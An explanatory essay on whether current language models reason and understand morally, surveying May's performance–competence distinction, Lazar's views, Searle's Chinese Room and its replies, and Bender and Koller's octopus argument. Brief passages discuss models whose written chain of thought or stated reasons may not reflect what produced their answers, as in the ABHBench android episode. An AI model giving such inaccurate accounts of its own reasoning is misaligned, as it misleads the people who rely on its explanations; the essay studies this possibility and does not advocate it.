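# Do current AI systems reason and understand morally? The arguments on both sides

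## What is being asked when people ask whether AI reasons morally

A large language model (a "model" for short) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Many people ask them moral questions, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what the models are doing when they answer well. Some think the models reason about right and wrong, while others think they produce text that sounds like moral reasoning, without understanding.

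The answer matters outside philosophy. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, point out that models already give personal moral advice to millions of people, help platforms decide which posts to take down, and inform doctors' diagnoses. They also increasingly act on users' behalf.

Suppose a man asks a current model whether he may lie to his wife about where he will be on Saturday, and explains that he is arranging a surprise party for her. The model tells him to go ahead, because the lie is small and she will learn the truth within days and probably be glad of it. It adds that if his absences have started to worry her, he should find some way to reassure her. Such an exchange is plausible. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar writes that anyone who puts a moral problem to one of the best models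 is almost certain to get a more sensible answer than most people would give.

On one reading of the answer, the model picked out what mattered (the purpose of the lie, how soon it ends, what the wife would want) and based its advice on those things. On the other, the model reproduced the way people write about white lies and surprise parties, which many people have written about and most judge the same way.

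Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*, has offered something like the second explanation. In 2023, three researchers at the Wharton School ran a blind comparison of his advice with ChatGPT's, and participants preferred ChatGPT's 59.6% of the time. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah said this was because the AI was persuasive and had found a "cultural average" in its training. The same explanation would fit any later model that learns from what people have written. But it is less dismissive of AI than it sounds, because a model can only give the average opinion about this husband's lie if it classes the lie with surprise parties rather than affairs. Sorting cases that way is a good part of seeing what matters.

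### How a language model is made and used

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that can encode the token's possible meanings, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. The vector for "bat" might start out with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

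The first stage of training is pretraining. The developers run the model over a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and at each position a training algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that in fact came next. The penalty is

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the actual token and the earlier $x$'s are the text before it. If the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave 1%, about 4.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions, so as to bring the penalty down.

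The text used at this stage includes advice columns, novels, court judgments and many quarrels. Keeping track of who promised what to whom makes it easier to predict an advice columnist's next sentence, and nobody has to label anything as right or wrong. Lazar holds that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding this way, though he finds it puzzling that they learn good moral reasoning from data that contain so much bad moral reasoning.

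To produce text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

A model fresh from pretraining continues documents, and post-training turns it into a useful assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions and good responses, then have people rate its outputs and train it to produce more of what the raters prefer. Developers can deliberately introduce moral content at this stage. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that it would train Claude on an 84-page "constitution", which it hoped would instil good judgement and an ethical character (Sibarium, 2026, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*). Some of the guidance is specific. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic notes that many people think it is fine to say you love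 a gift you dislike, but asks Claude not to tell even white lies of this kind.

If Claude gives a careful answer about white lies, part of the explanation may be that Anthropic wrote a careful paragraph about them. That makes the answer weaker evidence that the model worked anything out for itself, though the answer isn't necessarily a sham, since parents instil views about honesty in their children too.

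It is still unclear how much pretraining and post-training each contribute to a model's moral performance. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suggest that this performance depends both on whether the model has the relevant concepts, which pretraining can supply, and on how post-training teaches it to select considerations and apply them to a case. If so, a model may answer poorly because it fails to use knowledge it has.

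The strongest current systems are mostly reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model computes each step from the text so far, so it can use earlier results in later steps, much as someone does when working through long division on paper. Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that writing out steps improves results on tasks involving logic and relations. Researchers use the term faithfulness for whether the written steps reflect what produced the answer. They may not, since a model could arrive at "go ahead with the party" in some other way and still write a plausible list of reasons.

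Both sides can accept this account. "It only predicts the next token" fairly describes the pretraining objective, but it doesn't specify what procedure training built inside the network to meet that objective, and people disagree about that procedure.

### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether AI reasons morally may want to know whether it reasons at all, whether it understands what its words mean, whether it grasps moral reasons, or whether it acts on them. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

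Reasoning, in the plain sense, means getting from information to a conclusion by relevant steps. Keller and Eisenmann describe AlphaProof, a system that produced formal proofs at the level of a silver medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world competition for school students. This reasoning has no moral content. It need not involve much understanding of words either, because a formal proof is valid by its form, and a simple program can check every line without any information about what the symbols stand for.

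Everyday speech does not clearly separate reasoning from understanding. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program. An opponent who assumes that the program "wants" to keep its queen safe can often predict its next move without studying its code or committing to any view of what the program is really like inside.

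Someone can likewise understand the words of a moral rule without grasping the reasons for it. Suppose a new employee reads that staff must not accept gifts from suppliers. She could understand every word and obey the rule for years without seeing why it would be wrong to accept a case of wine. The gift could sway her judgement in the supplier's favour. If she sees that, she will also see the problem when the supplier offers her son a summer job, which the rule doesn't mention. Moral understanding here means grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to apply the reasons to new cases.

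Zhu and Lazar divide the reasoning part into four abilities, which the party example illustrates. They are noticing the relevant facts (she will know by Saturday night), turning them into moral considerations (such a brief deception does little harm to trust), weighing these against opposing considerations (she may be anxious in the meantime), and recommending something that fits the weighing. A model might list considerations very well and then give advice that has little to do with them.

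Another part of the question is whether AI acts on moral reasons. Lazar separates analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to do what they support, and notes that either can occur without the other. Someone may know that he should own up and still keep quiet, while someone who is bad at explaining why kindness matters may still be kind. Lazar also remarks that people who want to become better don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the quickest way.

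The reason a model gives for an act may not be what caused it. *ABHBench* (2026), a test that has models make choices in game scenarios, includes an episode in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, plays the leader of an android uprising and must either help a companion, Simon, or flee without him. The model chose to help, writing that it had just told the world that androids deserve dignity and that abandoning Simon would contradict this. That reason fits the act well, but it would fit equally well if the model had chosen on some other basis, for example because heroes in such stories rarely run, and then written a justification to match.

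### Moral performance and moral competence

Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence, which matches the two readings of the husband's good answer. He and a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, led by Julia Haas, used these terms in a 2026 paper in *Nature* on how to test models. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, however they are produced, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). May says it is possible to perform well without understanding.

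The difference lies in what the answer depends on, which May illustrates with a surprise party. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it serves a surprise party, so the party is a morally relevant feature, meaning a fact that counts for or against the act. The day of the week is not, because it makes the deceit no better or worse. The model's advice should therefore change if the husband is hiding an affair, but not if he moves the party to Sunday. It takes answers to many variants of the question, not just one, to begin to see whether the model's advice follows this pattern.

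Freire and colleagues trace the terms "competence" and "performance" to the linguist Noam Chomsky, for whom competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge and performance is its use on a given occasion. With people, we usually infer competence from performance without checking. If a twelve-year-old deals sensibly with ten unfamiliar dilemmas, we assume she understands them, because she has not read ten thousand discussions of them. May worries that a model may well have been trained on such discussions, including the standard test questions and experts' commentary on them. The same good answer is therefore weaker evidence of competence in a model than in the child, though it is still some evidence.

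The literature uses "moral competence" in several senses. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which, taken literally, would cover a system that follows good rules with no idea why they are good. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) defines it as a capacity to produce acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons, which is close to May's definition. Freire and colleagues also describe a much stronger sense, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and conclude that current models lack it. May's sense is the most useful for this dispute because it requires more than following rules but does not require feelings, so it doesn't settle the matter in advance.

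### Consciousness, responsibility and moral concern

Moral competence in this sense is different from consciousness, moral responsibility and moral patiency. A system is conscious if it has any experience at all. It is morally responsible if people can fairly blame it for what it does, and it is a moral patient if it has a claim on the moral concern of others.

A newborn baby has a strong claim on our concern but is neither competent at moral reasoning nor morally responsible. Lazar thinks shrimp might be moral patients, meaning that their interests should count for something, but are certainly not persons, by which he means beings who have rights against others and whom others can wrong. He thinks that on almost any plausible view a being needs some competence with reasons to be a person, though competence alone would not make it one.

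Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that an entity can deserve human-like rights only if it is conscious, and that current neural networks probably are not conscious. One could accept both claims and still think these networks are morally competent in May's sense. Some philosophers argue that nobody can really understand a moral reason without feeling, or without being answerable to others, but that is a substantive claim about moral understanding and needs its own argument.

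### Who stands where

May does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He objects in particular to talk of models' "moral expertise" because he thinks it presumes a capacity that no test can yet establish. Handoko, Siegel and Lee go further in *MoReBench* (2026), stating flatly that the systems do not fundamentally understand the values people project onto them. Lazar, by contrast, calls today's systems "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human", and his group's experiments have led him to think that many of the pessimistic results come from poor tests.

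Lazar's comparison with the median human concerns how good the reasoning is, while May's denial concerns what the answers are based on, so both could be right. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results do not settle whether models make their judgements for the right sort of reasons. Lazar and May do disagree about how much good reasoning across many cases reveals about its source. Lazar considers it evidence of a real capacity that models sort acceptable requests from unacceptable ones for millions of users. May wants to see answers to questions that no model could have encountered before, with the relevant and irrelevant details deliberately varied. Lazar also has a reservation. Current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a question, and he would trust their reasons more if their judgements across different cases had to be consistent with one another.

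## The Chinese Room argument and the replies to it

Lazar and May disagree about how much a model's good answers reveal about how it produces them. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle went further than May. He argued that a program's good answers could never show understanding, however new or varied the questions, because a person could follow the same program and give the same answers without understanding any of them. Searle aimed this argument, the Chinese Room, at the story-reading programs of his day. People now apply it to language models, which work very differently from those programs.

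### The story programs and the room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In an example from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, any reader would know that he didn't, although this isn't in the story. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because the programmers had supplied a "script", a stock description of what happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that the program explained how people understand stories. Searle called this position "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

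To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, then a third batch, with more rules for handing back certain characters in response to others. He can identify the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program and the characters he hands back the answers. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

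The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To them, his answers in the two languages look equally good. But he knows that the English stories are about hamburgers and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. Searle concludes that he understands nothing of the Chinese stories, and that Schank's computer, which has nothing he lacks, understands nothing either. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees (his French is better than his German) but says the computer has none.

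The Chinese Room argument does not depend on the choice of Chinese. A reader who knows Chinese can substitute a language they don't know, such as Hungarian. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) find it tendentious to treat a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as the model of unintelligible writing.

### The argument in steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the narrow version of the argument roughly as follows, where C is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese.

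1. If strong AI is true, there is a program C such that any system that runs C thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

One counterexample is enough to refute strong AI, because strong AI is here a claim about every system that runs the program, whether that system is a computer or a man with a pencil. The word "thereby" means that the understanding must come from running the program, so it would not help strong AI if Searle learned Chinese by taking classes.

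The wider argument aims to explain why the room lacks understanding. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, gives it in this form:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. Therefore programs alone neither amount to minds nor guarantee them.

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. A logician can write rules for turning some strings of symbols into others without specifying what the strings mean. Searle uses the room to support premise 3, since in it he has all the rules he needs to manipulate the symbols but still doesn't know what they mean.

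Searle denies only that anything understands solely because it runs the right program, which is a narrower conclusion than people often suppose. He accepts that a machine could think, because he believes that brains are machines and that they think. He also leaves open whether something built from silicon might think. To conclude that a particular computer understands nothing, he needs the further premise that a computer has nothing relevant to understanding besides its program. Someone who believes that Claude understands English could reject that premise and accept everything else.

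### If the man doesn't understand, does anything else?

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. He is only one part of that system, much like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rulebook, the stores of Chinese characters and the scratch paper. Proponents of this reply therefore deny that the system must lack understanding because the man does, which is the inference that premise 1 of the narrow argument is about.

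Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that isn't in him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means hamburger. Searle adds that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things, because one can describe digestion as information processing. This last point seems weak, because the systems reply credits understanding to something that runs a very demanding program for conversation, and nobody has described the stomach in a way that shows it running such a program.

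The memorising answer is better, but it assumes that a man must understand whatever some part of him understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from the philosopher Jack Copeland: parts of our brains may solve equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though most of us couldn't solve them if asked. David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who memorises the rules to someone with multiple personalities, only one of whom speaks Chinese.

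Searle anticipated this objection. He replied that the English "subsystem" knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and Searle and his critics disagree about whether the rest of the system knows more. Searle also complains that the systems reply begs the question by insisting that the system must understand. That complaint would be fair if the reply were offered as a proof of understanding. As an objection to Searle's proof, though, the reply only has to show that the system might understand even if the man doesn't.

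The virtual mind reply changes premise 1. Its defenders, including Marvin Minsky and Cole, think the claim should be that running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, distinct from both the man and the room. They think it was a mistake to claim that the computer, or the whole system, understands it. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against the revised claim. Cole imagines people outside asking the room personal questions in Chinese, such as how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao. The answers wouldn't give Searle's height, breakfast or opinions, so if anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle. A single program might also answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language, and deny in each that it knows the other. In that case, if anyone understands the questions, it may be two people.

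The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person could carry out an algorithm and so produce a disembodied understanding that does not affect his own consciousness. But Cole imagines neurons that are each conscious, and points out that they would find it just as implausible that their joint activity produced an understanding of English.

### Adding a body or copying a brain

Supporters of the robot reply concede more, because they accept that a program confined to a room understands nothing. They can therefore accept the whole narrow argument, but they deny that its result carries over to a computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Such a robot, they argue, could learn what hamburgers are much as a child does.

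Searle points out that the robot reply already abandons strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on causal links to the world as well as on the program. He then moves his room into the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. The camera gives him more symbols without telling him what they mean. Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that another kind might work. He admitted that nobody knew what the right links were.

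In the brain simulator reply, C is a program that reproduces, neuron by neuron, what happens in the brain of a Chinese speaker listening to a story. Proponents argue that if the speaker understands the story, the simulation should too. This challenges premise 2 of the narrow argument for this choice of C, even if Searle is right about Schank's programs. It also challenges premise 3 of the wider argument, because it suggests that a rich enough formal structure would also have meaning.

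Searle answers the brain simulator reply by imagining that the man turns valves in an enormous network of water pipes instead of manipulating symbols. Each connection in the network corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that it would be absurd to say the two together do. He argues that the simulation copies the form of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

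This answer rests on different evidence from the original case. In the room, Searle could report from his own point of view that he understood nothing, whereas here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he relies on the feeling that waterworks don't understand. The storm comparison isn't decisive either. A simulated storm wets nobody, but a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums, and the dispute is about whether understanding is more like rain or more like a sum. (Searle would say that even the calculator only manipulates symbols, and that we are the ones who take them for numbers.)

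In one variant of the thought experiment, surgeons replace a failed neuron in the brain of a man called Otto with an artificial one, which Searle operates by radio from his room. As Otto's disease spreads, they eventually replace a great many. Each replacement does what the old neuron did, so Otto talks as he always has. If Searle is right, Otto must at some stage stop meaning anything by what he says, though nothing he says will show it and his friends won't notice. Searle can accept this, since he believes that what a brain is made of may matter, but few people would find it easy to believe.

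### Other minds and unreliable intuitions

According to the other minds reply, we know that other people understand Chinese only from how they behave, so anyone who credits them with understanding should credit the room with it too. That means rejecting premise 2, or at least the claim that nothing in the room understands. Searle replies that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He says it can't be just computation and output, because the room has those without understanding. He admits that he would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but he would stop once he learned that it ran on a formal program.

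Critics object that if a creature could behave exactly like one that understands without understanding anything, natural selection could never have favoured understanding, because it works through behaviour. A defender can answer that evolution selected the behaviour, and that brains happen to produce it through understanding. In that case, behaviour is good evidence of understanding in creatures built like us but much weaker evidence in machines. Similarly, May trusts a child's good answers more than a model's because the two probably came about differently.

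Other critics question the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Larry Hauser objects to premise 2, arguing that Searle might understand Chinese unconsciously even though it seems to him that he doesn't. That is hard to believe, since Searle couldn't even use Chinese to order a meal. Our intuitions are more likely to be wrong about the system as a whole, because the room people picture is far too small and simple. Suppose a language model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Producing one token then takes roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions, and a man who did one every second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years. Dennett thinks that anything so slow would not be intelligent, and Tim Maudlin disagrees. Whoever is right, we can doubt that anyone can imagine such a process well enough to tell whether it lacks understanding.

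Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, make the point with a parallel argument. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An opponent might have replied that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone don't guarantee luminance. As proof, the opponent could have waved a magnet in a dark room, which would have stayed dark. Yet Maxwell was right, because the moving magnet does produce electromagnetic waves. It just oscillates too slowly, by a factor of about $10^{15}$, for anyone to see them. The Churchlands conclude that Searle isn't entitled to premise 3 of the wider argument, because he assumes what he ought to show. They agree with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they blame the kind of program it runs and expect more from networks that resemble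 the brain.

Searle rejects the parallel because electromagnetic waves are physical things with powers that scientists could go on to discover, while symbols considered purely as symbols have no physical powers to discover. He says that, at one level, premise 3 is true by definition.

That protects premise 3 but makes the conclusion less interesting. A program considered purely as symbols can't add two and two until a machine runs it, and a running machine is a physical system with many causal powers. In David Chalmers's parody of the reasoning, recipes are syntactic, syntax doesn't guarantee crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. Searle's best response is that a computer has the wrong physical powers, because the same program could run on beer cans and windmills. His case then depends on a claim about which physical powers produce understanding,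 and the only evidence the room provides for that claim is the intuition in dispute.

### Is a language model a rulebook?

As late as 2001, Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because a program that could converse in Chinese was still science fiction. Such programs now exist, but they are built in a way that neither Searle nor Schank had in mind in 1980. Schank's team wrote its scripts by hand, whereas training sets a language model's parameters.

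Once trained, though, a network is a rulebook in Searle's sense. Someone could print out the parameters with instructions for multiplying and adding them, and a patient man could follow the instructions without knowing what any token means. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) compares the room's explicit rules to a network's learned weights and concludes that neither the man nor the network understands. The comparison holds, but the conclusion follows only if Searle's argument works.

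Such a rulebook must also include methods for working out answers, so the man has to do more than look up each question and copy out the reply beside it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker can ask the room to multiply any two numbers, and no finite book could list all the answers. Having a method doesn't show that the room understands arithmetic, since a calculator has one too.

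Searle's argument is about any program, including one whose rules a network learned, and in 1990 he applied it to neural networks. He argued that one man working step by step can compute anything that a network's parallel units can. He also imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who know no Chinese and each play the part of one unit in the network. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, calls this extension fallacious. As with the original room, even if no person in the hall understands Chinese, it doesn't follow that the whole understands nothing.

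A defender of Searle could extend the thought experiment to include training. The man in the room would have a library of Chinese text, billions of random numbers, and a rule for adjusting the numbers whenever they predict the next character badly. After millions of years, he would have built a fluent model, but he still wouldn't know any Chinese. So if learning is just one more procedure to follow, it doesn't save strong AI from Searle's argument.

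Learning might also matter because, according to the philosopher Fred Dretske, an internal state gets its meaning from its history, through natural selection or learning. On his view, if lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced a perfect copy of a person, the copy would have no real beliefs. By the same reasoning, the states of a trained model might have meaning, while those of a model whose identical parameters came from a random number generator would have none. Dretske's view therefore supports Searle's claim that the program alone isn't enough for understanding, but it allows that trained models might understand.

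The virtual mind reply is also easier to picture now that so many people talk to AI assistants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions ChatGPT and video game characters as familiar models of a virtual agent. Post-training gives the assistant a fairly steady manner and set of opinions, but the same network can write as a gruff sea captain if a user asks it to. It would be odd to attribute the captain's opinions to the chips, so if anything here understands, it may well be the character.

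But having a distinct character does not prove understanding. A video game wizard may speak fluent Elvish, and nobody thinks he understands it, because a scriptwriter wrote his lines. Nobody wrote the assistant's lines in advance, so it is harder to credit all the understanding to someone else, although Searle would reply that the network can produce good lines without any understanding.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT answered in 2024 that it understood English words, but when then asked about Searle, it answered that it lacked genuine comprehension. Neither answer is much evidence of whether it understands, because models learn from text that is full of discussions of Searle, and developers can train them to talk about themselves in particular ways.

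### Wright's case that language models undermine the argument

In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, Robert Wright argues that the way language models work refutes Searle's argument. Searle said that computers have syntax but no semantics, which was arguably true of the programs of 1980. Wright says that a language model places words in a "semantic space". In a toy version with two dimensions, lethality and speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). A real model's space has thousands of dimensions, and words close together in it tend to have similar meanings, so "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree".

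Searle might object that this map relates words only to one another, not to things. Wright answers that many models now accept images, so someone can point a phone at an apple, ask what it is and what desserts to make with it, and get sensible answers. He also stresses that a model starts training with no manual and has to build the map by trial and error, whereas the manual in Searle's room matches one string of meaningless shapes directly to another.

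Wright defines understanding as information processing that works, in the important respects, like the processing in human brains when people understand. He sets aside whether understanding also requires conscious experience, and says that Searle's 1980 paper never mentions consciousness. The word does occur there in passing, but Searle's argument doesn't depend on it. Under this definition, Wright finds key elements of understanding in language models, though not all of them.

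A defender of the argument can answer with what Searle had already written about robots and neural networks. The man in the room could work out the distance between (8, 3) and (10, 10) without knowing that either point stands for an animal. Wright labeled one axis "lethality", but the network contains only numbers. An image reaches the network as more numbers, just as the robot's camera gave Searle more symbols. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle distinguished the intrinsic meaning of thoughts from the derived meaning that marks on paper get from their readers. On this view, the meaning of Wright's map is derived.

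Meaning outside a mind may not always depend on a reader. A photograph of Alan Turing is of Turing because of how it was made, even if everyone who looks at it takes him for someone else. A model's map of animals might likewise be about animals because of how training produced it. But a photograph understands nothing, so Wright also needs the model to use its map as someone who understands would. Whether it does is a question for experiments.

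Wright therefore weakens the intuition behind the claim that a program alone can't guarantee understanding, though he doesn't refute the claim itself. If the room's rulebook includes a detailed map of how things in the world resemble and differ from one another, it is less obvious that the room contains no understanding.

Searle's isolated room is an even poorer comparison for models that can act. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model that deletes a file and then can't open it, which provides corrective feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". They add that this feedback mostly reaches the model as text, and that they know of no test of whether it changes what the model represents. Searle would say that the feedback only gives the model more symbols to process.

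### Advice about a betrayal

Suppose a woman sends a letter in Chinese into the room. Her oldest friend, Wei, has been telling her relatives what she confided to him about her marriage, and she is tempted to reveal his secret, that he gambled away his savings. The man inside follows his rules for a very long time and hands back a page. It advises her to keep Wei's secret, because she is still bound by her promise even though he broke his, and because his children would suffer too if it came out. It suggests that she tell Wei what she has found out and listen to his side, and that she confide in someone else for now.

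This is sound advice, but the man who wrote it out doesn't know that the letter is about a betrayal, or what it is about at all. If the same letter came in English, he might give the same advice, but he would know what Wei had done, and might wince because he once did something similar.

The room could also pass the kind of test that May wants. If the woman had asked Wei to break the news to her family because she couldn't face it, he would not be betraying her, and good rules would produce different advice. If Wei's name were Jun, the advice would stay the same. It is hard to say whether this would amount to moral competence in May's sense. The room's output depends on the characters that mean "she asked him to", and a critic of Searle can say that this is how advice depends on a written consideration. Searle would say that the advice depends on the shapes of the characters, which only the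 people outside connect with promises.

If the advice had been terrible, nobody who knew the facts would blame the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits in its head, following his rules and unaware of the damage. He isn't guilty, because he isn't the agent. That doesn't show that the room or the robot contains another agent who is guilty, since the blame may belong to the people who wrote the rules.

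If Searle's argument succeeds, no behaviour could show that a program gives a system moral understanding. The woman could send a hundred follow-up letters with complications that nobody had ever written about, and perfect replies would prove nothing. Looking inside the system wouldn't help, because Searle allows his opponents any program they like. If a researcher found a neat representation of broken promises inside a network, Searle would count it as more syntax. Models could still give better advice than most people do, and could still reason in the thin sense in which a theorem-proving program does. But they wouldn't grasp why the woman should keep Wei's secret. Anyone who hopes to settle by experiment whether models grasp such reasons must reject a step of Searle's argument.

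If the argument fails, models may understand, but nothing yet shows that they do. A system that learned the word "betrayal" from text may have no idea what betrayal is, as the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue with their story of an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable. Understanding may also require consciousness, as Searle came to hold. A model might even understand every word of the woman's letter and still not see why a broken promise matters, like the employee who knows the rule about suppliers' gifts but has never seen the point of it.

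## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Someone who rejects Searle's argument and accepts that a machine could understand words may still doubt that it could learn their meanings from text alone. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every word is defined in characters you can't read, and looking those up only leads to more characters you can't read.

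Harnad thought that someone who already spoke another language might just manage to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, since people have deciphered dead languages using what they knew of the world and of their own language. But he thought nobody could learn Chinese this way as a first language. Some words have to connect to something other than words, and Harnad proposed that the senses make the connection. Other words can then be defined using those words. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and then pick out the first zebra she sees.

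### The octopus on the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied the problem to language models with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything A types. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable, and starts answering A himself.

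At first this goes well, because A and B mostly chat about their days. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but he has noticed that they appear in similar contexts to "nail" and "mango", and that B tended to be encouraging about those, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has no idea what she means and can't help, but the bear eats A before she discovers that he isn't B. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, a similar plea, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

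Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data about only one side of it.
4. Therefore a language model does not learn meaning.

Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Bender and Koller use "communicative intent" for what a speaker wants to get across, which lies outside language. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. They define meaning as a set of pairs, $M \subseteq E \times I$, where each pair $(e, i)$ joins an expression to an intent it can convey, and they define understanding as getting from $e$ to $i$. On these definitions, text supplies expressions but no intents, so more text won't help the octopus understand. They also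 imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. They say it would be ridiculous to ask such a model for a program's output.

A year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) relied on this argument when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together bits of language by probability and "without any reference to meaning". They were writing before ChatGPT, about models such as BERT and GPT-3. Their evidence included a case that Bender and Koller describe, in which BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance after researchers added negated versions of the questions so that the wording no longer gave the answers away.

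"Parrot" was a fair description of BERT on that test, but it fits the models of late 2026 much less well. They give usable advice when asked about the bear and the sticks. Bender and Koller expected a system that knew only form to fail eventually, because people keep finding new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Current models routinely handle new requests. Either more about meaning can be learned from form than Bender and Koller thought, or these models have learned from more than form.

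### Meaning as a word's place among other words

Some philosophers reject the first premise and hold that a word's meaning is its inferential role, the part it plays in reasoning. To mean *and* by "and" is to be ready to infer "it's cold and wet" from "it's cold" and "it's wet", and to infer each of those from "it's cold and wet". The word doesn't stand for anything in the world that one could point at. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have used this view to argue that language models can grasp at least some meanings, because the models learn relations between words. The view also suits words like "justice", since justice isn't something one can point at either.

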